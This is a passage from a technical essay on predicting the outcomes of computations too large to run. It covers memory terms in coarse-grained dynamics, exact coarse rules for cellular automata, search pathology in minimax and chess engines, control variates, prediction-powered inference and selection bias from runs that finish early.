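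Nonlinear systems rarely have such a convenient solution. Their orthogonal dynamics are an equation for a function of all the fine model's starting values, and solving it is generally harder than running the fine model. Gouasmi, Parish and Duraisamy (2016) point out in *A Priori Estimation of Memory Effects in Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* that the identity does not by itself reduce the work. It is a starting point for approximating the missing terms, and engineers call these approximations *closures*.

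### Optimal prediction

Chorin, Hald and Kupferman, in *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction*, consider an agent that knows the starting values of the kept variables and only a probability distribution for the rest. The aim is to predict the kept variables on average over the unknown starting values. Their example has four variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₂(1 + x₄²), dx₂/dt = x₁,

dx₃/dt = −x₄(1 + x₂²), dx₄/dt = x₃.

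These equations describe two oscillators, each of which becomes stiffer when the other is away from its resting point. The agent keeps x₁ and x₂, which start at 1 and 0.

To find the true average, Chorin and colleagues ran the full system many times with different hidden starting values. They compared it with three approximations. The crudest is truncation, which sets the dropped variables to zero and leaves an ordinary oscillator. *First-order optimal prediction* replaces x₄² with its average given x₂, which is 1/(1 + x₂²), so that

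dx₁/dt = −x₂ − x₂/(1 + x₂²).

This model has the right average force, but its solution oscillates forever. The true average decays because runs with different hidden starting values gradually drift out of phase.

The third approximation adds a memory term. Chorin and colleagues estimated its kernel by sampling, using the ordinary dynamics instead of solving the orthogonal dynamics. They show the results as curves, without error figures, and describe them as "interesting but not overwhelming". They also say the case is rather favourable and would look less striking if the starting values of x₁ and x₂ were exchanged.

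Estimating the kernel took about as much computation as finding the true average directly, so it saves nothing for a single starting point. But the kernel does not depend on the starting values of x₁ and x₂, so the agent can reuse it for any others with almost no further work. If the kernel and the true average each take an hour to compute, an agent studying fifty starting points needs about one hour instead of fifty.

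### Short memories can matter

Physicists often assume that the dropped variables change much faster than the kept ones, which makes the memory short. *Coarse-Graining of Overdamped Langevin Dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Hudson and Li, 2018) gives an example in which ignoring a short memory is a serious mistake. A particle moves through a landscape with friction and random kicks. The landscape has a narrow valley that winds along the curve y = τ sin(ωx), and the coarse model keeps only x.

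Averaging over y removes the bends and leaves a plain bowl, in which x moves straight to the bottom according to dx/dt = −μx. The real particle has to follow every bend. Hudson and Li worked out the effect of the memory by hand, using the fact that y settles quickly. Leaving out the random kicks, they got

dx/dt = −μx / (1 + τ²ω² cos²(ωx)).

With τ = 2 and ω = 10, values used in one simulation, the denominator averages about 200, so the model without memory predicts a descent about 200 times too fast. The corrected equation matched the average of full runs very well. A cruder correction, which took the memory's initial strength and treated it as acting at a single instant, gave incorrect behaviour because it is so large that it can push x away from the bottom of the bowl.

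The model without memory still gives exactly the right long-run distribution of x but is badly wrong about another class of questions. An agent that checked it only against long-run averages would never notice the problem. However, an earlier theorem bounds the model's error by an amount proportional to τ²ω², which the agent can calculate from the equations with little computation. A large bound warns the agent that the model may be inaccurate, though the error could still be small.

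### Estimating the memory in advance

Few systems are simple enough to work out by hand. Gouasmi and colleagues developed a numerical method for estimating the memory kernel before designing a closure. They replace the orthogonal dynamics with an ordinary differential equation that takes about as much work to solve as the fine model. This replacement is exact for linear systems but an assumption for all others, so they tested it by completing full runs of the fine model and calculating what the dropped variables had contributed.

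One test used Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, and kept 64 of about 1,000 wave components. The method reproduced the missing contributions to the shortest kept waves well but underestimated those to the longest, which carry most of the energy. It did better overall on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces persistent disorder, and the estimated memory was much shorter. On the Brusselator, a two-variable model of an oscillating chemical reaction, the results were good apart from some errors in size and timing. Gouasmi and colleagues did not run a coarse model with the estimated memory, so these tests don't show how accurate such a model's predictions would be.

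For an agent that cannot finish a fine run, the method has an obvious drawback. It starts from a finished run of n time steps and then takes roughly (n − 1)/2 times as much computation again. The Burgers test had 2,000 steps, so estimating its memory took about as much work as 1,000 full runs. (The agent can reduce this by computing only the recent part of the memory.)

In the Burgers results, the length of the memory fell roughly as a power of the number of components kept. This may be more useful, because if a similar law holds in other systems, an agent could measure the memory in a few small cases and extrapolate to a case it can't compute. Gouasmi and colleagues found the law in one problem, so the agent would first have to check that it holds in its own system.

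Researchers can also fit a memory kernel to recorded runs, but the result depends on whether the fitted equation can represent the right kind of memory. Suppose they fit a simple exponential decay, which has no memory, to the two-variable system with k = 1, x(0) = 1 and y(0) = 0, using the values of x at times 0 and 1. The fitted rate is 0.57, which gives x = 0.06 at time 5, while the true value is 0.50. An equation with an exponential memory could fit the same run exactly and predict the rest of it, but the researchers would need a reason to choose that form.

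### Following the whole distribution

Stauffer, Gorji and Lunati (2026), in *Surrogate Trajectories Along Probability Flows*, avoid the memory term by continually updating the average over the dropped variables. In their account, first-order optimal prediction keeps using these variables' initial distribution, while their method uses the current distribution of the full state. They prove, under some smoothness conditions, that the resulting paths give the kept variables exactly the right distribution at every moment. Each path is still approximate, because the method sets the noise term to zero.

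The system with k = 1 shows the difference between these two kinds of accuracy. Suppose x(0) and y(0) are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent learns that x(0) is 1. On average, x then falls to 0.5. First-order optimal prediction still assumes that x provides no information about y, and predicts that x will fall to 0. The updated version accounts for the correlation that develops between x and y, and predicts 0.71.

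The method gets the distribution of x exactly right, although its figure of 0.71 is wrong for this starting value. Over all possible starting values, the standard deviation of x falls from 1 to 0.71, and the method reproduces this by shrinking every path to 0.71 of its initial value. An agent can therefore rely on the method completely to find how widely x will vary, but not to forecast x from a known starting value.

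Stauffer and colleagues tested the method on three systems of ten variables, keeping one variable in each: a linear system, a linear system with random kicks, and a nonlinear system whose starting distribution had two peaks. The method was most accurate where the kept and dropped variables influenced each other only weakly. In the linear system, the error fell exponentially as they kept more variables. The method also handled unlikely starting values better than ordinary sampling, which produces few relevant runs for them.

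The method has to compute how the distribution of all the variables changes before it can follow any one of them. Stauffer and colleagues represent that distribution by polynomials. Polynomials of degree three need 286 coefficients per variable in a system of ten variables, and about 168 million per variable in a system of a thousand. After this first stage, the agent can quickly study any choice of kept variables, so this method too is useful mainly to an agent with many questions about one system. Stauffer and colleagues leave versions of the first stage that need less computation to future work.

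### Exact coarse rules for cellular automata

In all of these methods, the agent chooses which variables to keep and has to deal with whatever memory results. It could instead search for variables that need no memory. Israeli and Goldenfeld reported such a search in 2004, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had called a system *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut to its later states, as with some Life patterns, and had suggested that such systems are why complex phenomena are so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that scientists seldom need every detail, and that the large-scale behaviour of an irreducible system might still be predictable.

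They tried to find exact coarse models for all 256 *elementary* automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a way to sort blocks of N cells into fewer kinds, as they had sorted the pairs of rule 128 into black and white. They first computed what a block becomes after N steps, given its contents and those of the blocks on either side. A sorting works if, whenever two sets of three neighbouring blocks have the same kinds in the same order, their middle blocks also become the same kind after N steps. The search quickly gets hard as blocks get longer, because there are 65,536 ways to sort blocks of four cells into two kinds and more than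 four billion ways to sort blocks of five.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working coarse model for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, each together with its mirror image, its colour-swapped version, and the version with both changes. The researchers did not know whether these rules have no coarse model or whether finding one would take more computing power than they had. In their 2006 paper, they argue that the chance of finding a coarse model approaches one as the blocks get larger.

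The count of 240 is a poor guide to how useful the coarse models are. For example, rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but its coarse model is the very simple rule 128, which treats each block of three cells as black only if all three are black. This works because three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, so long black stretches shrink steadily from both ends. In a random starting row, one block in eight is black. After three fine steps, one in 512 is black, and after six, one in 32,768. From then on, the coarse model correctly predicts hardly any black blocks, but it contains no information about the complicated patterns that remain.

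Rule 110 is a more important case because it can emulate any computer and so counts as irreducible. *Prediction* (2010) describes it as "relatively simple and predictable" after coarse-graining, which is too generous. The simple coarse model only distinguishes five-cell blocks colored white, black, white, black, white from all other blocks. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the model's only prediction, which is always right, is that the pattern will be absent after the first coarse step.

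The more detailed coarse models of rule 110 shorten the description very little. For blocks of 11 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld report a reduction of 463/2048, which most naturally means they eliminated 463 of the 2,048 possible blocks. Identifying a block among the remaining 1,585 still takes up to 10.6 bits, compared with 11 for the full description.

Israeli and Goldenfeld explain why exact coarse models can be uninformative. Sometimes the discarded detail has no effect on what happens later, and then the coarse model is as complex as the original. In other cases the detail has large effects, but only on differences that the sorting ignores. A complex rule can have a simple coarse model only in the second case, so the simplicity comes from leaving out things that happen. They also constructed an irreducible automaton with a more informative coarse model. Each cell follows rule 110 and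 rule 128 side by side, and the coarse model keeps only the part that follows rule 128. But the two parts never interact, so the example is little help with systems whose parts do.

The exact coarse models found so far therefore don't help an agent that wants to know the share of black cells under rule 110. If the agent keeps the share as its variable, it has to allow for memory and noise. If it instead searches for a coarse model without memory, it can't choose which questions the model can be used to answer.

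### What short runs can reveal

The test for a cellular automaton needs little computation and gives a guarantee that the other methods do not. For blocks of four, the agent runs the fine model for four steps on each of the 4,096 possible rows of twelve cells. If the sorting passes, the coarse model is exact for rows of any length and any number of steps, so the agent can be certain that it would agree with a million-step run that the agent could never carry out. A finite list covers every case because each cell has two possible colours and depends only on its neighbours.

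No finite list covers a system with continuous variables, but short runs can still be informative. The agent can start several runs with the same values of the kept variables and different values of the dropped ones. In the two-variable system with k = 10, if x starts at 1 and y at either −1 or 1, then after half a time unit x is decaying at a rate of 0.90 in one run and 0.88 in the other, so the starting value of y barely affects the rate by then. With k = 1, the rates are 2 and 0 and stay there, so the agent can learn from two short runs that it can't simply drop y.

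A check that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. If a dropped variable takes 100 time units to have a noticeable effect, runs of half a unit will agree with each other and with the coarse model, so the agent will have no sign that the model will fail later.

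## Does more computation always give a better estimate?

On the third view, computation that uses up nothing of value can never hurt an agent, because the agent can ignore a result it has reason to distrust. This works only if the agent can tell which results to distrust. Board games are a good test of whether longer computations give better answers. The rules of chess are a complete fine model that nobody can compute in full. The coarse model is a *static evaluation*, a score given to a position without looking at the moves that follow. A crude one adds up the values of a player's pieces and subtracts the values of the opponent's.

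### Looking a few moves ahead

*Minimax* search uses both models. The program applies the rules for a fixed number of moves, gives the positions it reaches a static evaluation, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. If s(g) is the static evaluation of position g, the value of g after a search of depth d is

v₀(g) = s(g),

v_d(g) = the largest v_(d−1) among the positions one move later, if it is the program's turn, and the smallest if it is the opponent's.

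For example, suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions with scores of 3 and −1, and move B allows two replies, leading to positions with scores of 1 and 0. The opponent would choose the reply that scores −1 after A and the one that scores 0 after B, so the program plays B.

A search that reaches the end of the game on every line gives an exact answer. Any shorter search depends on static evaluations of the positions where it stops. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, notes that programs work backwards from these scores as if they were correct.

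Minimax can choose a move because of an evaluation error at the edge of the search. UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* describe a program that is bound to lose a knight. By sacrificing a pawn, it can delay the capture until just past the edge of the search, so the knight looks safe. It sacrifices another pawn on its next turn for the same reason. It ends up losing pawns worth more than the knight, and then the knight as well. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*.

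A deep search can still stop too early. Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) retells Jonathan Schaeffer's story of a game between his checkers program, Chinook, and the champion Marion Tinsley. Chinook was searching 20 moves deep and reported an advantage. Over the following moves its assessment fell to equality and then to trouble, and Schaeffer's team eventually resigned. Tinsley had seen on move 11, one move after Chinook's mistake, that he was winning. Schaeffer reckoned that Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost, so doubling the depth would not have been enough.

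### How errors can grow with depth

Take a position that is lost for the player to move, because both available moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. If the static evaluation misjudges each of these independently with probability 0.1, a search one move deep reads the position correctly only if it gets both right. It therefore goes wrong with probability

1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

A static evaluation of the original position would be wrong only 10% of the time. With ten losing moves instead of two, the search would be wrong 65% of the time.

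Won positions are easier to evaluate. If one of two moves wins, the search misses the win only if it evaluates the winning move wrongly and the losing one correctly, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But the two effects don't cancel over a longer search. For example, a random tree can have two moves in every position and a forced win for the player to move in about 62% of positions at every level. If the static evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, a search of this tree gets about 14% of positions wrong at a depth of two moves, 19% at four and 25% at six. To stop the error growing, the static evaluation would have to make about a third fewer mistakes for every two moves of extra depth.

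Looking further ahead can make decisions worse, which researchers call *search pathology*. Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered this independently around 1980. According to *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005), both were trying to explain why minimax reduces the error of static evaluations, but found that it increased the error in their reasonable-looking models.

Nau then showed that it occurs in an actual game, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented to study how efficiently programs search, rather than to produce this effect. The board is a square grid with a random 0 or 1 in each cell. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts what remains in half horizontally and discards one half. They take turns this way until one cell is left. The player who moved last wins if that cell is a 1 and loses if it is a 0.

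The obvious static evaluation is the number of 1s left on the board. It is sensible but fallible, because positions with the same count can have different winners. Suppose two moves remain on a two-by-two board with two 1s. If both 1s are in the same column, the first player keeps the other column and wins. If there is one in each column, the second player wins.

Nau calculated the probability that a search picks the right half when one half is a forced win and the other a forced loss. With up to seven moves left, deeper searches tended to choose better. In longer games, extra depth increasingly often made the choice worse, unless the search came within a move of the end. This happened even though the count of 1s becomes much more accurate as the game goes on.

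### Why chess escapes the problem

This result would not have matched the experience of most chess programmers. *Minimaxing*, an article on the theory and practice of the method, says that deeper search usually improves decisions significantly, and attributes pathology to assumptions that do not hold in realistic domains. It was difficult to identify which assumptions were responsible.

According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), the most common answer is that nearby positions in real games are alike. Nau and Pearl were among those who proposed it. In Pearl's game the cells are independent, so knowing one half of a board doesn't help predict the other. Two chess positions one move apart share nearly all their pieces, so a static evaluation that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the other. If the evaluation were always right about both replies in the earlier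 example or wrong about both, the search would be wrong about the lost position 10% of the time instead of 19%. That is the same error rate as the static evaluation without search, so shared errors can explain why searching deeper does no harm, but not why it helps.

Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a different explanation. In Pearl's game every line of play has the same length, whereas a chess game can end in checkmate at almost any point. Abramson ran the same program with two evaluation functions. The search was pathological with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels. Where wins can occur at various levels, a deeper search replaces some of its estimates with exact results.

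Mitja Luštrek, Matjaž Gams and Ivan Bratko questioned the assumption that every position is either won or lost. Their model in *Is real-valued minimax pathological?* (2006) uses real numbers for both true values and static evaluations, and it was not pathological. Their earlier paper, *Why Minimax Works*, gives a reason that does not depend on nearby positions being alike. Values tend to be further apart lower in the tree, so more positions there are clearly good or clearly bad. Suppose static evaluations have a typical error of one pawn. A position truly worth 0.3 pawns will look bad 38% of the time, but one worth 3 pawns will look bad only about 0.1% of the time. So even if the evaluation has the same numerical error at every depth, it can make fewer mistakes about who is ahead in deeper positions.

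Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2007) explain in *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* (Slovenian for "Why search deeper?") that taking a maximum can also reduce the error itself. If two replies are both worth exactly 0 and their evaluations have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the larger evaluation has a standard deviation of only 0.83, though it is too high by 0.56 on average. But a program chooses by comparing moves, so overestimating them all by about the same amount does not change its choice.

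Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, returned to the question with simulated game trees and experiments on two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. As *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises their results, looking ahead does most harm when three conditions hold:

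- there are many moves in each position;
- the values of nearby positions are not closely related;
- the static evaluation takes only a few distinct values.

Coarse scores matter because they produce ties, which the program has to break at random. Most chess positions have many possible moves, but neighbouring positions are similar and engines score them on a fine scale.

Nau and colleagues found situations where looking ahead hurts in all three real games, and concluded that pathology is more common than people had thought. That makes *Minimaxing* too confident, although deeper search can still be better overall in a game with a few such situations. More computation can also hurt in other fields. *Thinking Too Much* describes this as a practical problem for programs that find paths on a map, and higher-order estimates of what a neural network does can be worse than simpler ones when the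 network is small.

### Comparing engines with the exact truth

*CHSM8* (2026) measures the benefit of search by playing a chess network, ChessLFM, with and without it. ChessLFM has an Elo rating of 1687 when it chooses each move in a single pass through the network, and 2001 when it uses its own search to depth 3. A gap that size means that the stronger player scores about 86% of the points. The search also raises the time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds, so the gain is about 63 Elo points per doubling of time.

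These gains usually shrink as computation increases. A typical chess position has 20 or more legal moves, so without shortcuts, searching one move deeper takes at least 20 times as much work. Even if each extra move of depth added the same number of rating points, each extra second of search would add less than the one before.

A chess program can win games despite making mistakes, because its opponents may make the same ones. *Endgame tablebases* reveal these mistakes in positions with up to seven pieces, because they store the computed outcome of perfect play. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, on nearly all endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

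Leela's neural network produces a *policy*, which is a probability for each move, and a *value*, which is a forecast of the result. Without search, the engine plays the move with the highest probability. With search, it runs a number of simulations, each of which follows promising moves to a new position and uses the network's value for that position to update its opinion of the moves that led there. The test used a weak network from early in training and a strong one from much later. It produced these numbers of mistakes:

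| Endgame | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |

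Search removed between 90% and 100% of the mistakes in every row, but better static judgment removed even more in most rows. In five of the six four-piece endgames, the strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak network with 400 simulations. The exception was queen against rook.

The returns also diminished quickly. In won positions with pawn against pawn, the strong network chose wrongly 0.439% of the time without search. The error rate was 0.010% with 400 simulations, 0.003% with 800 and 0.0015% with 1,600.

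The figures in Haque and colleagues' paper don't quite support their claim that deeper search consistently helped in these endgames. In drawn queen-against-queen positions, for instance, the error rate rose slightly when the budget went from 400 to 800 simulations, then fell back at 1,600. The rise amounts to a few positions at most, so it isn't evidence of pathology, but it does show that extra search can make individual decisions worse.

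Judging a computation by its progress can mislead an agent. In one position examined, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy slightly favours the pawn move, so Leela plays correctly without search. But the network's value forecast is better for the king move, and the search chooses that move with up to 1,600 simulations. The engine plays the pawn move only from about 2,700 simulations on. An agent that compared the answers after 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations would have seen the same wrong move each time and might well have concluded that the answer was settled. In another position, both the policy and the search were wrong until about 12,000 simulations.

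Small searches went wrong where the network's values were poor, but in the endgames that Haque and colleagues examined, deep searches eventually corrected these errors. This fits the theory fairly well, since the search amplified errors in its static evaluations until it was deep enough to confirm the win.

### Strong chess without search

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to play strong chess without looking beyond its next move. It scored the position after each legal move and played the move with the best score. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) rates it at 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess and says it showed that grandmaster-level play is possible without search.

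In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that the evidence doesn't justify the word "grandmaster". The same program was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other engines. Nobody has tested networks of this kind in slow games, where an opponent has time to look for the network's mistakes.

Searchless programs have improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a network whose design reflects the geometry of the board. On a scale where the 2024 model is rated 2299, the new network is rated 2374 when it picks a move in a single pass and 2466 when it scores each legal move. The single-pass version uses less than a fiftieth of the 2024 model's computation per move.

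The best engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These ratings come from a different list of opponents than the searchless ratings, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. The full Leela engine played more than 100 points stronger with Monroe and colleagues' network than with an older one, and it beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. So a better static judgment also made the search better.

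These networks still depend on searches done before the game. Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions for every move, and their network learned to guess the results of those searches. Such networks may also look ahead internally to some extent. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a Leela network's choice of move depends heavily on internal activity associated with later moves.

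A static evaluation learned this way is reliable only for positions like the ones it was trained on. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 2024 model dropped closer to amateur level in Chess960, where players shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game. The pieces still move the same way, so a program that searches can follow lines of play as accurately as before, although its static evaluation may also be less accurate.

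Success on one type of question doesn't guarantee success on another, even in ordinary chess. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a searchless network only on puzzles with a known solution. It improved more than any other version at solving them, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points, so an agent that chose a network by its puzzle record would have picked a weaker player.

### How Stockfish corrects its static evaluations

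Stockfish learns from its own searches while it plays. It evaluates a position statically, searches it, and records the difference between the two results. It then adjusts the static evaluation of later positions with the same arrangement of pawns. The developers call this record *correction history*.

Suppose positions with a certain pawn structure keep getting static evaluations of about 0.5, while searches return about 0.2. The correction for that structure moves towards −0.3, and Stockfish evaluates the next such position at closer to 0.2 before searching it. According to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, which credits the idea to another engine, Caissa, a deeper search changes the correction more than a shallow one, but no single search can change it by more than half its maximum. The original version limited the total adjustment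 to 32 of the engine's internal units. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901* (2024) adds similar records for other pieces, and a code clean-up in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1642* (2026) shows that the method was still in use in May 2026.

This combines the first view with the second. Stockfish relies on its static evaluation more or less depending on how accurate it has been, and keeps a separate record for each class of positions. This record also affects how much the engine computes. Stockfish skips part of its search when the static evaluation exceeds the required score by a large enough margin. In a January 2025 version, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025), that margin depends on the correction history, the record of past errors. Over 545,504 test games, the new version won 141,957 and lost 140,885, a gain of less than one Elo point.

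Correction history is limited because the search results are themselves built from static evaluations. Stockfish can record only how far the static evaluation is from the result of an unfinished search, not how far it is from the exact answer. If the static evaluation overrates a type of position and every position the search can reach is of that type, the two results agree and Stockfish records no error. Chinook's 20-move search, for example, would not have shown that its tenth move was a mistake.

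The rules of chess define the game, so the fine model Stockfish uses can't be wrong. Its exact prediction is the result of perfect play, and a deep enough search is always a good source of corrections. A weather simulation, however, can be wrong about the weather, and a correction learned from it by the same method can then make a good coarse prediction worse.

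## Do the few finished runs speak for the unfinished ones?

An agent that can finish a few runs of its fine model can use them to correct its coarse one. Suppose an engineer wants to know the average load on a bridge over 10,000 possible storms. Her fine simulation takes a day per storm, so she simulates only 20, picked at random. A rule of thumb predicts the loads for all 10,000 in a minute, and its predictions average 50. For the 20 simulated storms, the fine simulation's loads average 3 higher than the rule of thumb's predictions. Her corrected estimate is 50 + 3 = 53.

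The rule of thumb's predictions can be far too high or too low overall without making this estimate of the load less accurate. If they were all 30 lower, the average gap would be 33 instead of 3, and the estimate would still be 53. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the predictions rise and fall with the fine outputs.

### Control variates

Statisticians call a cheap prediction used in this way a *control variate*. Let f̄ be the average fine output over the n finished cases, c̄ the average coarse prediction over the same cases, and m the average coarse prediction over all N cases. The estimate is

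f̄ + α(m − c̄),

where α is a weight that the agent chooses. With α = 1, this is the engineer's calculation in a different order. If her 20 storms happen to be mild ones, f̄ and c̄ will both be low. She can see how far c̄ falls below m, and she raises her estimate to match.

Let σ_f and σ_c be the standard deviations of the fine and coarse outputs, and ρ the correlation between them. If N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

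(σ_f² − 2αρσ_fσ_c + α²σ_c²) / n.

It is smallest when α = ρσ_f/σ_c, which gives

σ_f²(1 − ρ²) / n.

Suppose the fine outputs have a standard deviation of 10. With 20 finished runs and no coarse model, the standard error is 10/√20, or 2.24. A coarse model with a correlation of 0.9 multiplies this by √(1 − 0.81), which brings it down to 0.97. The engineer would have needed about 105 finished runs to do as well without the coarse model. As *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) notes, a better correlation brings a greater reduction, and the gain is very uneven:

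| Correlation | Standard error with 20 runs | Equivalent number of plain runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 1,005 |

The weight also affects the standard error. If the coarse predictions have a standard deviation of 20, they exaggerate the differences between storms. Simply adding the average gap gives a standard error of 2.65, which is worse than having no coarse model. With the best weight, 0.45, the standard error is 0.97 again.

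The engineer has to estimate the correlation from the same 20 runs. If her estimate is 0.9, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.76 and 0.96 (assuming roughly normal outputs), so her 20 runs may be worth anywhere from 47 to 255 runs.

All of this concerns the average over the 10,000 storms. For a single storm that she has not simulated, even the best linear correction of the coarse prediction is typically off by 4.4, and more finished runs won't reduce that. Larger errors for individual storms can also cancel out in the average. If the rule of thumb is 10 too low for storms from the west and 10 too high for storms from the east, the average gap may be zero, which wouldn't tell her how far off the rule will be for next week's storm.

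### Dividing a budget between two models

Coarse runs also take computation, so the agent has to decide how many coarse and fine runs to do. An older method, multilevel Monte Carlo, uses a sequence of models from coarse to fine and adds up the average differences between neighbouring models. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger point out in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* that such methods typically rely on models whose errors shrink at a known rate. Their method, *multifidelity Monte Carlo*, can also combine models that don't form such a sequence, such as simplified physics models and curves fitted to data. It chooses how many times to run each model by weighing the computation a run takes against the model's correlation with the fine model, as *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026)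 explains.

With one coarse model and N coarse runs, the variance under the best weight is

σ_f² × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N).

If a coarse run takes a thousandth of the work of a fine one, a budget of 20 fine runs covers 19 fine runs and 1,000 coarse ones. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is then 1.04, nearly as low as with unlimited coarse runs. But if a coarse run took half as much work as a fine one, any split of the budget between the two would give a larger standard error than 20 fine runs alone, even at the same correlation.

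Peherstorfer and colleagues report speedups "by orders of magnitude" over using the fine model alone, in both linear and nonlinear examples. Such speedups require very good coarse models. Even if coarse runs took no computing time, a single coarse model would need a correlation of about 0.95 with the fine model to make the computation ten times shorter, and about 0.995 to make it a hundred times shorter. The method also assumes that the agent can draw cases at random and finish every fine run it chooses to do.

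### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought a similar correction to machine learning in 2023, under the name *prediction-powered inference*. A researcher has a few labelled cases, whose answers are known, and many unlabelled ones, for which she has only a program's predictions. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the procedure as drawing a conclusion from the unlabelled cases, then removing its bias with a *rectifier* estimated from the labelled ones. When she is estimating an average, the rectifier is the average gap, which was 3 in the engineer's case.

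The predictions don't have to be accurate. With a poor predictor, the gaps vary more from case to case, which makes the confidence interval wider but not misleading. The method does assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones, and that the predictor wasn't trained on those labels. Training on them would make the gaps smaller in the labelled cases than elsewhere.

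PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, estimates the weight α from the data, so that a bad predictor gets little weight. It came out in a statistics journal in 2026. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites it and several later variants, including one for evaluating AI models at the lowest cost.

The engineer chose her 20 storms at random, so she knows that they represent the other 9,980. A researcher who uses labels that someone else collected often doesn't know why that person measured those cases and not others. An agent that relies on whichever runs happened to finish has the same problem.

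### When only the quick runs finish

A time limit selects the quick cases, which may also be the ones the coarse model handles best. Suppose 80 of 100 runs are easy, with an average gap of 1 between the fine output and the coarse prediction, and the other 20 are hard, with an average gap of 11. The true average gap is 3. If only the easy runs finish, the agent will add 1 instead of 3. If the gaps among the easy runs have a standard deviation of 2, it will report a standard error of 0.22 for an estimate that is off by 2. Finishing more easy runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

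The distortion can be enormous even when nearly every run finishes. The earlier search looked for a y that makes 61y² + 1 a perfect square. Suppose the search is repeated with 61 replaced by each of the 90 whole numbers up to 100 that are not perfect squares, and each search is limited to a million values of y. All but two of the searches succeed, and their answers average about 6,900. The other two would have ended at 6,377,352 and 226,153,980, and including them raises the average to about 2.6 million.

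The agent can fix this if it finishes at least some of the hard cases and knows what share of them it has finished. In the example with gaps, it could finish all 80 easy runs and a random 2 of the 20 hard ones, then count each of those 2 ten times. On average this gives the right correction of 3, though the estimate will be noisy with only two hard runs. If the agent can't finish any hard runs, no weighting will help, because there are no hard results to weight.

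### Answers that arrive later and later

An agent could instead try to learn how results change as computations grow. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies an agent that watches many small computations finish and has to predict large ones that it can't run. For example, it might see a physics simulator move a ball around many small environments and have to predict where the ball will end up in a large one. The agent has a list of forecasters and must work out which to follow, but the answers to its questions arrive after delays that can grow without limit.

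Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show why the obvious approach of following the forecaster with the smallest total error so far fails. Their example, like the one that spoils calibration for logical inductors, uses blocks of questions that grow tenfold. A fair coin decides the first answer, a second coin the next ten, a third the next hundred, and so on. The forecasters must make all their predictions about a coin before seeing how it landed. The best possible forecaster always gives heads a probability of 1/2, so its squared error is 1/4 on each question. A gambler always predicts heads with certainty, so its squared error is either 0 or 1.

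Suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads. After these 1,111 predictions, the gambler's total error is 111 and the best forecaster's is about 278, so the gambler looks much better. If the fifth coin lands tails, the totals become 10,111 and about 2,778. The ranking keeps reversing forever, because each new coin decides about nine tenths of the predictions made so far.

Averaging doesn't help, because the lead is always a sizeable share of the total. If a second gambler always predicts tails, any forecaster's average error will repeatedly be well above that of one of the two gamblers. Giving later predictions less weight works for this sequence but fails if the blocks grow faster.

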